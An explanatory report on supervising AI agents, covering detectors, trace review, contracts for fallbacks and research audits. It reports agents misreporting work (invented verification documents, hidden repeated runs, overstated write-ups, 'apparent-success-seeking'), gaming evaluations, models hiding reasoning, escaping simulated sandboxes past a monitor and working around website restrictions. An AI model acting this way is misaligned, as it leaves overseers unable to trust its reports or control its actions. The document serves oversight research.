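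FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, so Yang and colleagues recommend using it to support a reviewer, not to replace one. The comparison also leaves out claims that the human annotators could not judge true or false from the records, and those claims are probably harder for a detector too. Like the linking systems, the detector examines only the claims an agent makes, so it does not catch omissions. Yang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave things out. They also warn that training an agent against an imperfect detector may teach it to evade the detector.

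### How people read the records

A person still has to use these records to decide whether to accept the work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first, people worked with the agent and its ordinary step-by-step trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

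The second study compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time if they saw a flowchart of its process, and 65% of the time if they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers did not balance the tasks across the designs, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. But the participants' explanations fit the result, since several said they accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. A good plan could make a reviewer too trusting in the same way.

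For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace and linked each item to the step and screenshot behind it. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace.

| | Ordinary trace | Linked interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
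| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose most when people accepted a wrong answer. The study had too few participants to rule out a real improvement in accuracy, but it gives no reason to assume that a better display improves people's judgement.

Some of the false confidence may have arisen because the interface's notes, which the researchers wrote by hand, followed the agent's own reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly treated a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. A deviation record would have the same problem if the agent filled in every field, so the display should show which fields software recorded and which the agent wrote.

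Participants did like seeing the agent's assumptions, and several wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. Such a record would contain both. One participant in the second study preferred the list of requirements because the other two summaries gave no sign that anything was missing.

### When models stop writing down their reasons

The log can show that the bank refused access and that the agent then used 0.90, but not why the agent chose an average over the bank's published file. Until now, the best evidence of the reason has often been the text a model writes while it works out what to do. As AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains, developers typically have a second AI model read this reasoning along with the agent's actions. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, part of the British government.)

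This source is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

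Choosing an average exchange rate is far easier than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could plausibly do it without writing about the choice. The newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

A harness could ask the agent to give its reason when it changes the method. The answer would be useful as an explanation, but it would still be the agent's own account, with no earlier reasoning to check it against. A reviewer should therefore give it less weight than the logged records of the refused request, the source of the substitute and the approvals, which are available whether or not the agent explains itself.

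Those recorded actions are not a complete safeguard either. In another AISI test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a version of the model with its safeguards turned off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that took the most complicated actions, but an agent can swap one exchange rate for another with only a web request and a multiplication.

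## Contracts that say which fallbacks are allowed

With a contract, the user can settle beforehand which changes of method are acceptable, instead of learning about a change from a deviation record after the agent has made it. Disputes over substitutions predate AI agents, and one of the best-known American court cases concerns a brand of pipe.

### The pipe in George Kent's walls

In June 1914, the building firm Jacob & Youngs finished a country house for George Kent at a cost of more than $77,000. The contract called for wrought-iron pipe made in Reading. The following March, Kent learned that some of the pipe came from other factories. By then most of the pipe was inside the walls. The architect ordered the firm to replace it. The firm refused and sued for the last $3,483.46 of the price. Open Casebook's *Conditions and Substantial Performance*, an online collection of contract cases,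 reprints the judgment.

New York's highest court ruled for the firm in 1921, by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo's majority opinion depends on the difference between a promise and a condition. An owner can claim damages from a builder who breaks a promise but still has to pay for the work, whereas the owner need not pay if the builder fails to meet a condition of payment. Cardozo treated the pipe clause as a promise because the departure looked small and innocent. The subcontractor and the architect had both overlooked the brand, and the firm had offered to prove that the other pipe was equally good. Under what lawyers call *substantial performance*, a builder who has done the job in every important respect can collect the price, minus compensation for minor defects. Here the compensation was the loss in the value of the house, which was close to zero, rather than the cost of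 opening the walls.

Cardozo set limits on this leniency. A court must weigh the purpose of the clause, the owner's wishes, the excuse for the departure and the harshness of enforcing the exact terms. Builders have no general licence to install whatever they consider just as good, and those who deliberately depart from the contract get no leniency.

Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the firm had been grossly negligent. At most 1,000 of the 2,000 to 2,500 feet of pipe met the contract. The firm's superintendent had pointed out the clause to the plumbing foreman, and they had checked the first delivery, but nobody checked the later ones. McLaughlin also thought Kent needed no reason for wanting Reading pipe. Even if the choice was "a mere whim", Kent had contracted for that pipe.

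The majority accepted that parties can make every term a condition if they use clear enough words. Strict wording alone may not be enough. Kent's contract also required the firm to replace defective work, but in a short second ruling, *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), the court read that clause as another promise, with damages as the only remedy. A federal court read an insurance policy in a similar way in a 1976 case that Open Casebook also reprints. The policy prohibited tobacco farmers from destroying their stalks before an inspection, but they ploughed them under. The court held that the farmers had not automatically lost their cover, because a neighbouring clause used the words "condition precedent" and this one did not.

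An agent that receives bad rates from the bank without any sign of an error is like the careless subcontractor, while one that reads the bank's refusal and uses an average anyway is closer to the deliberate builder. Cardozo was lenient partly because nobody could hand back pipe built into a house, and he noted that strict conditions are fairer when the owner can return the goods. Recalculating three invoices takes only minutes, so a user can reasonably make the source of the rates a condition of accepting the work, provided they write that condition down.

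### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

Programmers have a more exact kind of contract. In *design by contract*, a method that Bertrand Meyer developed from earlier work by Tony Hoare, each component of a program comes with three sorts of statement:

- A *precondition* must be true before the component runs. For a currency converter, every invoice needs an amount in dollars and a rate for its date.
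- A *postcondition* must be true when it finishes. Each amount in euros equals the dollars multiplied by that rate.
- An *invariant* must stay true throughout. The original dollar amounts do not change.

Components fit together when the postcondition of one satisfies the precondition of the next. If the component that fetches the rates fails, the converter's precondition is not met. A program that checks its contracts stops there, but an agent can get a rate of 0.90 from another source.

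### Contracts for agents

The method does not carry over to agents unchanged, because they work from instructions in ordinary language and behave differently from run to run. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, set out a version that allows for this. Their contract has six parts, shown here with possible entries for the invoices:

| Part | What it covers | Entry for the invoices |
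|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The state before work starts | Every invoice has a date and an amount in dollars |
| Hard invariants | What must always hold | Every rate in use comes from the bank |
| Soft invariants | What should hold, with time to recover | A note beside each amount names any fallback |
| Hard governance rules | Firm limits on the agent's authority | The agent sends nothing outside the company |
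| Soft governance rules | Limits with time to recover | No more than one request to the bank per second |
| Recovery map | What to do after breaking a soft rule | Add the missing note; wait before the next request |

A single hard violation breaches the contract. For soft rules, the framework scores each step by the share that hold:

soft score = soft rules that hold / all soft rules

Suppose the agent switches to the bank's published file and has not yet written the note. One of the two soft rules fails, so the score is 0.5. If the contract sets a tolerance of δ = 0.1 and a recovery window of k = 2 steps, the score must return to at least 1 − δ = 0.9 within two steps. With only two soft rules, both must hold to reach that score. Using an average rate breaks a hard rule, so there is no recovery window.

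No one can guarantee that an agent always complies, so the contract also sets a probability *p*. The agent satisfies the contract if two conditions each hold with probability at least *p*: it breaks no hard rule during the session, and whenever the soft score drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least that level within k steps. With *p* = 0.95, the agent could break a hard rule in up to one session in twenty and still satisfy the contract.

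Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents under contract in 18,000 runs in which one agent handed work to the other. Fixed rules, with no AI judge, scored whether each agent kept its contract. When both agents were copies of the same Mistral model, both failed in 90.0% of the runs in which at least one failed. With that overlap, if each copy fails in 10% of runs, both fail in about 9.5%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A user who has a second copy of the model check whether the first kept its contract therefore gains much less than the separate failure rates suggest. Using a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing one from another company made no reliable further difference.

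These results are about how failures coincide. They do not show how often a contract prevents a bad substitution.

The framework also evaluates each step without reference to earlier ones, but a fallback depends on what has already happened. The agent may use the published file only if the bank's service has failed, so someone would have to store that fact as part of the current state. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) instead checks the sequence of tool calls, using a logic that can express order. Its contracts separate assumptions, which the agent's surroundings must meet, from guarantees, which the agent must meet. In its refund example, the policy service must supply valid authorisation, and the agent must then keep refunds within the authorised limit. For the invoices, the assumption would be that the bank returns the rate for the date requested. If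 the bank's service ignores the date, the assumption has failed and the agent has not broken the contract, although the total is still wrong.

Some systems focus on blocking bad actions. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition and a response, such as requiring the user's confirmation when the agent is about to make a payment above a set amount. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further by requiring the agent to prove that each call respects the contract before the call can run. In its travel example, the agent may spend at most 2,000, disclose data only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated 7 or higher. A small program checks the proof, a task much easier than finding it. The proof relies on the task's records, so the agent can still book a bad hotel if its recorded rating is wrong.

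Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends contract-first decomposition, in which people divide a task into parts whose results they can verify before they delegate it. They can check a result directly if they have the skill, tools and authority to judge it and it is not very subjective. If one agent passes work to a second, which passes some to a third, each has to verify the work it receives. An invoice agent that sends another agent to fetch the rates should therefore check where those rates came from before using them.

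### A contract for the three invoices

The user could attach this to the plan before approving it:

1. **Result.** Write each amount in euros and the total. Beside each amount, give the rate, its date and its source.
2. **First method.** Use the rate from the bank's online service for the date of the invoice.
3. **Permitted fallback.** If the service refuses or fails, use a saved copy of the bank's own daily rates, such as its published file, and declare this in the work report.
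4. **Forbidden.** Do not use average rates, rates from other sources, or rates from memory.
5. **Otherwise.** Leave the amount blank, stop, and report which request failed.
6. **Acceptance.** The user accepts the work only if clauses 1 to 5 hold.

Clause 6 makes the other clauses a condition, which Kent's contract failed to do. Clause 5 matters just as much because it lets the agent comply without producing a total. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) includes this option in its definition of a contract, which can accept a justified refusal to answer or a referral to a person as well as a finished result. GPT-5 cheated far less when Zhong and colleagues gave it a similar way out of impossible tasks.

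Software can enforce much of this without any built-in rules about currency conversion. The harness could block writes to the file until each rate matches a recorded reply from the bank for the right date. An average of 0.90 from another website would fail this check, as would an invented 0.90. If the agent used the published file, the harness could add the declaration itself.

An undetected fault is harder to guard against. If the bank's service returns 0.90 for all three dates without an error, the work passes because every rate has a matching reply. The user could require the agent to stop when several dates share the same rate, but they would have to think of that rule in advance.

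### When to ask

A contract works best for cases someone has already decided. In other cases, the agent has to choose between asking and going ahead. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework mainly for limiting time and resources, leaves to future work contracts that specify when approval is required.

One simple rule compares the expected loss with the cost of an interruption. Let *q* be the chance that the user would find the substitute unacceptable, *L* the loss if so, and *c* the cost of asking. The agent should ask when

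q × L > c

Suppose an unacceptable rate would take the accounts department 180 minutes to correct, and asking a question takes 10 minutes. If there is a 20% chance that the rate is unacceptable, going ahead would lead to an expected 0.20 × 180 = 36 minutes of corrections, so the agent should ask. At 2%, the expected time is 3.6 minutes, so it should proceed. The break-even point is 10/180, or about 5.6%.

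The weakness is that the agent estimates *q* itself and may get it wrong. An agent that puts the chance at 2% when it is really 20% will proceed, and on average this loses 26 more minutes than asking would. An agent that puts it at 20% when it is really 2% will ask, which wastes only 6.4 minutes. With these figures, an agent that is unsure of its estimate should lean towards asking. The user can set *L* and *c* in the contract so that the agent estimates only *q*. The agent need not estimate anything for fallbacks the contract names, since the user has already accepted the bank's file and rejected the average.

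Disclosure can also change whether the agent should interrupt. If the agent proceeds and clearly labels the rate, the user may catch the problem before anyone relies on the total, and the loss might be only 40 minutes. At a 20% chance of a problem, the expected loss is 8 minutes, so proceeding with a clear note is slightly better than interrupting. This works only while the user can still undo the result.

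The delay from asking also depends on when the user can reply. A question asked at midnight may hold up the work until morning, unless the agent has something else to do.

### Checking partway through a long task

The rule above applies when the agent knows it has a choice to make, so it does not help when the agent has made a mistake without noticing. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies when software should bring the user back to check its work even if nothing appears wrong. The paper traces the idea to Horvitz, who used expected utility to decide when a system should offer a service, but only for single decisions.

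In an initial study, eight people each supervised agents on five tasks. They usually checked whether the final result looked right, went back through the steps to diagnose an error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the later steps. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to check.

The researchers turned this pattern into a formula. If the user last checked at one step and will next check at a later one, the expected time is:

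time to confirm + P(no error) × time for the rest + Σ P(first error at step m) × (diagnosis + correction + redoing + time for the rest)

The sum covers every step at which the first error could have happened. Software works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total. More frequent checks take more of the user's attention, but they leave fewer steps to search and redo. Long tasks need frequent checks because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each of eight steps right 87.5% of the time completes all eight without an error in only 34% of runs.

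Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people use both approaches on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when the error came late.

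The bank's refusal would come early, so a check just after the agent fetches the rates could save most of the work. The benefit would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent, since every task in the main comparison contained a planted error. The model also covers only time and leaves out mistakes in the user's check, although participants in the first study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the estimated error rate.

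### When users write their own rules

If users knew which actions they wanted to allow, they could decide once and avoid most of these questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

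One group of participants approved or refused each action themselves. For a second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. People in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | AI review | User's own rules |
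|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The participants with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the AI review group was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control.

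Most of the rules left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When prompted about overreach actions, they approved two-thirds, and these approvals account for 133 of the 148 that went ahead in this group.

It is unclear why they approved so much. People inclined to refuse may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of overreach in this group went ahead, counting automatic decisions, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action. The scenario had no real consequences, and Yan added participants to the third group after the random assignment, although the result was similar without them.

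The study also affects the rule for asking, which assumed that the user always catches a bad substitute. If the user approves a share *r* of them, the agent should ask only when

q × L × (1 − r) > c

With *r* at 0.668, the break-even chance in the invoice example rises from 5.6% to 16.7%. This number is only an illustration, because overreach in a simulation isn't the same as a bad exchange rate. But it shows why a user who already knows that an average is unacceptable should forbid it outright rather than leave it to a prompt.

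Firm rules can also be too broad. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions, but also 11 that the tasks required. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on patterns in repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to one recipient but still asking before messaging new recipients. Similarly, an accounts department that approves the bank's published file several times could add that file to the contract as an allowed fallback.

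### What developers tell their models to do

When a contract doesn't say which fallbacks are allowed, the model follows its developer's standing rules. OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant to notify the user and seek approval if it can't finish a task within the agreed scope. Claude's constitution puts more weight on the time lost by stopping. It tells the model to look for ways to avoid long waits, such as asking a question while continuing to work, or keeping its choices clear and reversible. But if a safeguard blocks the task, the constitution says it is much better to report that the task can't be done as specified than to get around the safeguard.

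Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct is the most direct of the three. According to a September 2026 report in *THE Journal*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail the task if the only alternative is to work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

All three favour stopping over bypassing a restriction. They apply less clearly to the invoices, because the bank has refused access only to its own service, and the agent doesn't bypass that refusal by taking a monthly average from a public website. Only the agreement with the user makes the average unacceptable. A contract therefore replaces a vague question about scope with a specific prohibition, which the model should respect under its standing rules.

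Claude has nonetheless worked around restrictions on real websites, so a user with a firm requirement still needs software to enforce it.

### Unlisted failures and unenforceable clauses

No one can list every way a task might fail. Suppose one invoice is dated on a Saturday, and the bank publishes no rates at weekends. The service and the published file both work, but neither has the rate that the contract requires. Many accountants would use Friday's rate, but the contract doesn't allow it. Under clause 5 the agent stops, and the user loses perhaps ten minutes to a question with an obvious answer. Adding one line to the contract prevents the same delay next time. An open-ended clause such as "or use another reasonable rate" would also avoid the delay, but it would allow the agent to use the 0.90 rate again.

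If this contract takes 15 minutes to write, whether it is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose the bank refuses access in one run out of ten, and without the contract the agent would always choose a bad substitute. If each mistake wastes 180 minutes, the contract saves an average of 18 minutes per run, which is more than the time spent writing it. If the total is for a rough budget and a mistake wastes 10 minutes, the contract saves an average of one minute per run and needs 15 runs to make up the writing time. For most one-off jobs, a single sentence naming the unacceptable substitute is probably enough.

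The agent could draft the contract, and a user who knows the work could correct it fairly quickly. The danger is that people may approve clauses they have not considered, as they may with the assumptions in a long plan.

Some clauses are also harder to enforce than they look. To enforce "Never delete anything", for example, software has to recognise which tools can delete things. Yan built a system in which an AI model sorted tools by their descriptions, and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The system failed to block 14% of the tools that the rules prohibited. Sending uncertain cases to the user only reduced this to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Timing can also be a problem, because *Agent Contracts* notes that halting a model partway through a run would need support from the companies that provide the models.

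Other clauses depend on judgement. A harness can check that a rate came from the bank, but not that an agent "chose the most suitable method" or "considered the important evidence". *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the user keep dividing such a task until each part has a verifiable result. The invoices divide easily into dates, rates and multiplications. If a task can't be divided this way, a second model could judge whether the agent has complied, but when Bhardwaj and colleagues paired two copies of the same model, both copies usually failed on the same runs.

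## Research work whose results are hard to check

Some research results are much easier to check than others. A computer can verify some mathematical proofs line by line, while a specialist may need hours to find an error in a physics paper. When a result is harder to check, the user depends more on knowing how the agent got it.

### A proof that a computer can check

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. With n switches, there are 2^n settings to try. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, defines the hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant c >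 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn).

Both companies also have versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Once a proof passes, how it was found doesn't matter. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal model found the core algorithm with no human input, so there was no plan for anyone to approve.

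Lean checks the theorem written in the file, which may not be the theorem someone meant to prove. Bill Gasarch raises this problem in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026). If a file defined 3-SAT so that each list of conditions could contain only one, a fast algorithm would be trivial, and Lean would accept a proof that it works. Anthropic acknowledges in notes on its proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes these notes and adds that Anthropic kept the file containing the statement short so that a person could read it.

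OpenAI's paper and its Lean file do differ. The paper gives the first of these running times, and the file proves the second, which is slightly slower:

2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

2^O(n × (log log n)² / √log n)

Refuting the hypothesis requires the exponent divided by n to fall below every constant c as n grows. With base-2 logarithms, constant factors ignored and log n set to 2^40, the first ratio is 40 / 2^20, or about 0.00004, and the second is 1,600 / 2^20, or about 0.0015. Both shrink towards zero as n grows, so either is enough. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, compared the Lean statement with the intended result and found that it correctly expresses the result with the weaker bound.

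Both Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while the papers used a model of an ordinary computer. Novaknown reports that Carlos Toledo, who replicated the work independently, published checks in November that close this gap. Toledo notes that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". A person still has to check that short statement, but doesn't have to read the whole proof.

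A theorem can also be correct without being what the user needed. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every setting unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Someone who had asked for faster scheduling software would have a valid proof, but their software would not run any faster.

### Calculations with a known answer

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, but a specialist may already know the answer to a particular calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to compare and hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web access, solved 49 of them at an average cost of $2.33.

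The researchers had first counted several of those answers as wrong. When they went back to the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol on six collections of physics questions. In the three collections drawn from public exercises and exams, they attributed 148 of 152 apparent errors to the question, the reference solution or the grading software, and four to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the same quantity was written as √6P/18 in the reference solution. In those three collections, the physicists reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt, so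 the audit provides little evidence about wrong answers that a grader accepted.

An answer key is therefore fallible, but it can still reveal a change of method. In one of Chandra and colleagues' problems, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a published paper instead of using the data the prompt specified. In another, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used formulas for five dimensions when the problem had four. Both substitutions produced wrong numbers, so the researchers knew where to look for a mistake, but new research usually has no known answer to compare against.

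### A physics paper with no answer key

In *Vibe physics*, on Anthropic's website, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research paper in December 2025. The paper concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris spray when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one value of the C-parameter, and Claude's job was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself and limited himself to text prompts, without editing files or pasting in his own calculations.

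The planning was unusually thorough. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each proposed a plan, the three models merged the best ideas, and Claude expanded the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Schwartz told Claude to revise the plan as it learned, so a departure from the original would not by itself have meant something was wrong.

Some deviations were easy to spot. Claude announced that it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, which anyone with the task list could see. By the end of the third day, it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found problems when reading it closely.

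| What Schwartz wanted | What Claude did | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Plots in which theory and simulation agree | Adjusted parameters until they matched, without finding the underlying errors | Schwartz had it compare the draft with its task files one by one, and questioned a term that looked wrong |
| An uncertainty band based on three kinds of variation | Dropped one kind because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to look smooth | The plot looked too good |
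| A central formula for this system | Copied one from a different physical system without adapting it | Schwartz spent hours confirming where the error was |
| A check that the formulas reduce to known results | Wrote "verification" documents with invented coefficients | Schwartz challenged the documents |
| Code that implements the paper's formula | Simplified the formula to resemble other examples | Hours of debugging |

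The uncertainty band shows why looking at the finished figure was not enough. To estimate the uncertainty of a prediction, physicists vary certain quantities in the calculation and record how far the result moves. Suppose the three kinds of variation, called hard, jet and soft, move it by 8%, 4% and 3%. A common way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(8² + 4² + 3²) = 9.4%

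Without the hard variation, the combined uncertainty is √(4² + 3²) = 5%. The band is then about half as wide, which makes the prediction look almost twice as precise as it is. The plot doesn't show that a term is missing. Schwartz says the correct plot in the published paper looks similar to the faked one.

The copied formula did more damage because every later result depended on it. It looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the error right away either. When he asked Claude to double-check, it eventually stopped finding mistakes, although the formula was still wrong. One short prompt got Claude to derive the missing part properly, but only once Schwartz knew which part to name.

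The first draft took three days, and getting the results right took about another week. Much of that week went into standard cross-checks, such as confirming that the answer does not depend on arbitrary choices in the calculation. Schwartz had to name each check because Claude could not identify which ones to run. Claude then ran each in about five minutes, and every check turned up bugs. Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini review the calculations. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but he still found a few places where all of them had missed terms.

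Schwartz also found that if he kept pressing Claude, it would eventually give him the answer he seemed to want. This is a particular risk when the supervisor is wrong, like the experts in TheoPhysEval, because the agent could abandon a correct result to agree with them.

Even with all this checking, the project took two weeks, compared with the three to five months Schwartz estimates he would have needed without AI. He is proud of the paper, which contains a new theorem. But the checking required an expert who could have done the calculation himself. This is one person's account of an older model, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

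### Write-ups that are better than the research

Newer models have also overstated research results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

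Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI excluded gains outside the task's scope and accounted for slower training.

When the agents made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and reported favourable results. Training involves chance, so this makes a useless method look better. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

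The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that the mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups were not directly untrue. A checker that tested each sentence against the records might have passed most of them, because the problem was what the agents left out. The evidence was in the transcripts, where the researchers could read about the repeated runs and the agents' reasons for them.

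The same transcripts were less useful for tracing where an idea came from. GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI tested later, had probably seen the human paper in training. It searched the code for the method's name, based its own version on the method, and didn't mention the method in its write-up. The search happened to leave a clue in the transcript, but a model can reuse a published idea it remembers without making any tool call that a log would record.

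Even a score earned without cheating can fail to measure what the researchers want. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, nine Claude agents reached a near-perfect score in five days on a research task about making AI systems behave as intended. When Anthropic applied the winning method to its production model, the improvement was not statistically significant. The agents had also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation.

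### Apparent-success-seeking

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt argues that such cases share a cause. In his experience, models oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while reporting that they have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks that software cannot easily check. He calls this tendency *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the model tries to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other goals.

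Greenblatt suspects the cause is motivated reasoning combined with habits that earned rewards in training. He does not think current models are pursuing a hidden plan or sabotaging the work on purpose.

In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a style of code that allows interruptions. The model wrote a plan that made this goal clear and included testing. It then added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

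Direct questions worked in several of his other cases too. An agent that was merging several attempts at a task did not point out that one of them had cheated, but said so immediately when asked. A user can easily ask, "Which parts of the plan did you not carry out?" This is a weaker check than reading the log, since the answer is still the agent's own account.

#### The proposed cause

Greenblatt attributes the tendency mainly to the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's behaviour shifts towards whatever earns a higher score. A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to work that looks complete and 0 to work with a visible failure. If the agent attempts the hardest part of a task, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it skips that part and says nothing, the grader notices 20% of the time.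 The average scores are:

- attempt the hard part: 0.6
- skip it silently: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Training would favour skipping work when checks often miss the omission. If automatic tests caught 95% of omissions, skipping would earn an average reward of only 0.05, and the model would learn to attempt the work. This would explain why the problem is worst where checking is hardest. This is a hypothesis, because Greenblatt inferred the cause from how finished models behave and had no access to their training.

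#### Why AI reviewers can miss it

Another model can review the work. Greenblatt finds this useful in straightforward cases but describes several ways it fails. An agent that starts its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that make the review more lenient. Reviewers often miss cheating unless someone tells them what kind to look for, and they have occasionally believed a misleading write-up even when they were looking for the right kind of cheating. High marks can also be a poor guide to progress, because runs that cheat look better but accomplish less.

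He also tried making an agent complete an exit checklist. Software let the agent stop only after it had written a sentence confirming that the whole task was done. The agent sometimes wrote this sentence when the task was not done, and the software could not prevent that.

These failures suggest a reviewer should start with the files and the log, and read the agent's write-up last or not at all. The user should also write the reviewer's instructions. Neither precaution helps when the reviewer would make the same error as the agent, as when all three of Schwartz's models missed the same terms.

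#### Forecasts, caveats and replies

Greenblatt estimated a roughly 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and a roughly 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both estimates are for tasks similar to his own, scaled to what future models can do. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist in work that is very difficult to check, where experts disagree and verifying the work is hardly easier than doing it.

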